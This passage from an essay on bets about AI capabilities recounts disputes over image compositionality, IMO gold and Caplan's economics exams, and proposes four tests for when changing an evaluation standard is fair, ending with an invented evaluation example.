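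Even careful judges continued to disagree. In January 2024, Chen's team gave DALL-E 3 two scenes out of five, one short of a win, which outraged some prediction-market bettors. Late that year, Alexander gave another Google model, Imagen 3, three out of five, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave it four, although that score was based on only four images per prompt. They were probably judging different pictures. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

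In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet, which Alexander had described as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality", the ability to combine parts correctly. But Marcus argues that five published prompts can't show such mastery, because developers could have trained their models on them. He asked GPT-4o for a new scene, with a three-headed bear, a bicycle without wheels and other oddities, and it failed four times in a row.

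In June 2022, three years before the result, Marcus wrote that the real question was about the general problem, not particular prompts, so he did not change his standard afterward. Alexander's own article shows GPT-4o getting a more complicated scene slightly wrong. The bet settled whether a generator could draw three of these five scenes by the deadline. It also provides some evidence about compositionality in general, but "master" was too strong a word.

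### A bet on the mathematical olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. In early 2022, they published their estimates of the chance that AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more and Christiano at 8%. They bet credibility instead of money, in amounts set by their estimates. If AI succeeded, the likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour would be 0.16/0.08, or 2, which is one *bit* of evidence. If it didn't, the ratio in Christiano's favour would be 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, though Christiano added that a smaller adjustment would be reasonable because neither of them had studied the question closely.

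Christiano and Yudkowsky appointed no outside judge. On the forecasting site Manifold, the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve as "yes" if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Users spent years asking what the terms meant. They asked whether the AI had to read problems and write proofs in a formal language, and according to one user, Christiano said he would concede whether it did or not. They also asked whether the system had to exist before the contest began. Christiano's wording suggested that it did, while Yudkowsky had spoken only of the capability existing by the end of 2025. A user argued that running a newer model on the latest problems should count if the model had never seen them.

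In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal score, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. He didn't contest the result over the computing budget or the lack of official supervision, though he could have. Both systems failed the sixth problem, which human contestants also found the hardest. Christiano had separately given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and had said that a gold medal without it would change his views somewhat less. He said this in 2022, so it can't have been an excuse for losing in 2025.

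A second prediction market shows how much the wording mattered. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* describes a market that would resolve as "yes" only if one of two prize organisations, the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, showed that an AI had won its challenge. Its last listed trades priced "no" at 99.9 cents on the dollar. Traders were almost certain that 2025, the year Christiano conceded, would count as a failure under these rules.

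### A bet on economics exams

ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's autumn 2022 labour economics exam. Caplan, who teaches at George Mason University, expected AI to keep disappointing people and made a bet with Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, an AI of Barnett's choice will sit Caplan's six most recent midterm exams, once each, by 30 January 2029. If it gets an A or A− on at least five of them, Barnett wins $500. Otherwise, Caplan does.

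Caplan grades the exams himself, which gives him a conflict of interest, so Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok. Tabarrok can exclude a flawed or unfairly graded exam and replace it with an earlier one. If he excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled.

Within three months, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed, where 60 was enough for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the exam had entered the model's training data. He tested this properly by giving GPT-4 an exam for a new course with no earlier exams. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, and Caplan accepted in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that his doubts had been wrong.

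Some readers objected to the grading. GPT-4 lost 5 of 15 points on a question about universal basic income, partly for not saying that an experiment would show supporters the policy was misguided. One reader said this penalized GPT-4 for disagreeing with Caplan's politics. The complaint seems fair, but the lost points didn't change the grade, because GPT-4 scored 74 and needed only 50 for an A.

Caplan admitted to being badly wrong about the pace of AI, but he didn't concede the bet, because he still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. He wasn't changing the standard, because a model with a 90% chance of an A on each exam would still get fewer than five A's out of six about 11% of the time. Barnett also graded GPT-4's first exam, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, and was not yet sure that the model was good enough to win. The bet remains open until 2029, but today's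 models are far stronger than GPT-4, so Caplan's chance of winning must now be tiny.

In 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet that AI would not soon write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He conceded early, by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

### When a change is fair

These cases suggest four tests for whether a change of standard is fair. The tests apply equally to critics and to people who want the model to pass.

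1. **The old result still counts as a pass.** Kocijan and colleagues called the Winograd challenge defeated, and Marcus agreed that Alexander had won. A critic who says that the model "didn't really pass" has to show that it broke the rules that were in force, or that someone marked it wrongly, as Alexander had marked Imagen.
2. **The critic names the flaw, and it would matter for human test-takers too.** A student who had seen the questions beforehand could pass without understanding the subject, so contamination is a fair objection. "It's only pattern-matching" is not, unless the critic can say which new problems a pattern-matcher would fail and a person would solve.
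3. **The new rule applies to future attempts.** Alexander excused the robot farmer after seeing the picture, which is the kind of leniency that people rarely extend to the other side. Agreeing on robots, and on what a robot farmer looks like, before making any images would have avoided much of the argument.
4. **The critic says what would now be enough.** The statement has to be specific enough that the critic could lose.

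A correction to a faulty test is an exception to the third rule, because it can also apply to old attempts. When Apple's researchers dropped the unsolvable puzzles from "The Illusion of Thinking", they removed items that no one could have passed. The corrected answer key in the invented example also repaired a faulty test. Whoever makes such a correction should apply it to every model and person that took the test, including those whose scores will fall.

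Marcus only partly meets the fourth test. He predicted that examples of compositional failure "will still be easy to find at the end of 2027", which could turn out to be false, but he didn't say how easy. He found half a dozen failures in GPT-4o in under an hour, so he could base a threshold on that. For example, he could say that he will concede if a panel of teenagers, given an hour each with the best image generator, can't find six scenes that most people could sketch correctly but the generator can't draw.

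Marcus also has to choose new examples, because published ones become less useful as tests. GPT-2 had failed one of his older puzzles, which asked what follows if everyone in Springfield loves Susan and Peter lives in Springfield. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader pointed out that newer models answer it easily and asked whether denying that they reason would be moving the goalposts. Marcus replied that well-known examples make poor tests, because developers can train on them. That is true, but it applies to every example a critic publishes, so it can't settle the argument. Another reader responded more usefully by altering two of Marcus's old image prompts to ask for a purple sphere on a stack of blocks and a horse riding a cowboy. ChatGPT drew both correctly.

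A critic whose changes all pass the four tests may still be wrong about machines. Suppose a critic says that machines lack common sense, proposes a test, sees a machine pass, finds a real flaw in the test and proposes a better one, and that this happens five times. Each change may be reasonable, but each pass was also some evidence against the critic's view. After five passes, the critic should be much less confident that a machine will fail the sixth test.

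### Three requests about the 91

In the invented example, three people ask the evaluator to change something after the result comes out.

A reader wants the pass mark raised to 95 because a computer ought to be better at sums than people. The evaluator declines because the announcement compares the model with the tested adults, who averaged 90, so the average adult would also fail at 95. The claim that the model is accurate enough to do a company's payroll is different and needs its own test, for which a pass mark of 95 may even be too low.

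A teacher notices that multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the third gives the right answer to many of the problems, even if you don't read the story. The evaluator checks this as Elazar did, by replacing nearly every word except the numbers with nonsense. The model still gets 31 of the 100 problems right, and ten new adults average 28, so the flaw is real and affects people too. The model's official score of 91 is still a pass, because the adults who set the pass mark could use the same shortcut, but it is weaker evidence that either they or the model understood the stories. The evaluator adds this to the report and writes a second version of the test, in which similar numbers call for different calculations. Forty more adults will take it before any model does, and their average will be the new pass mark.

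The company that makes the model asks for a smaller change. It wants the headline to give 96, the model's score with a code tool, because its customers will have such a tool. The report already includes that score, but the headline stays at 91 because the evaluator chose the conditions for the official run in advance.
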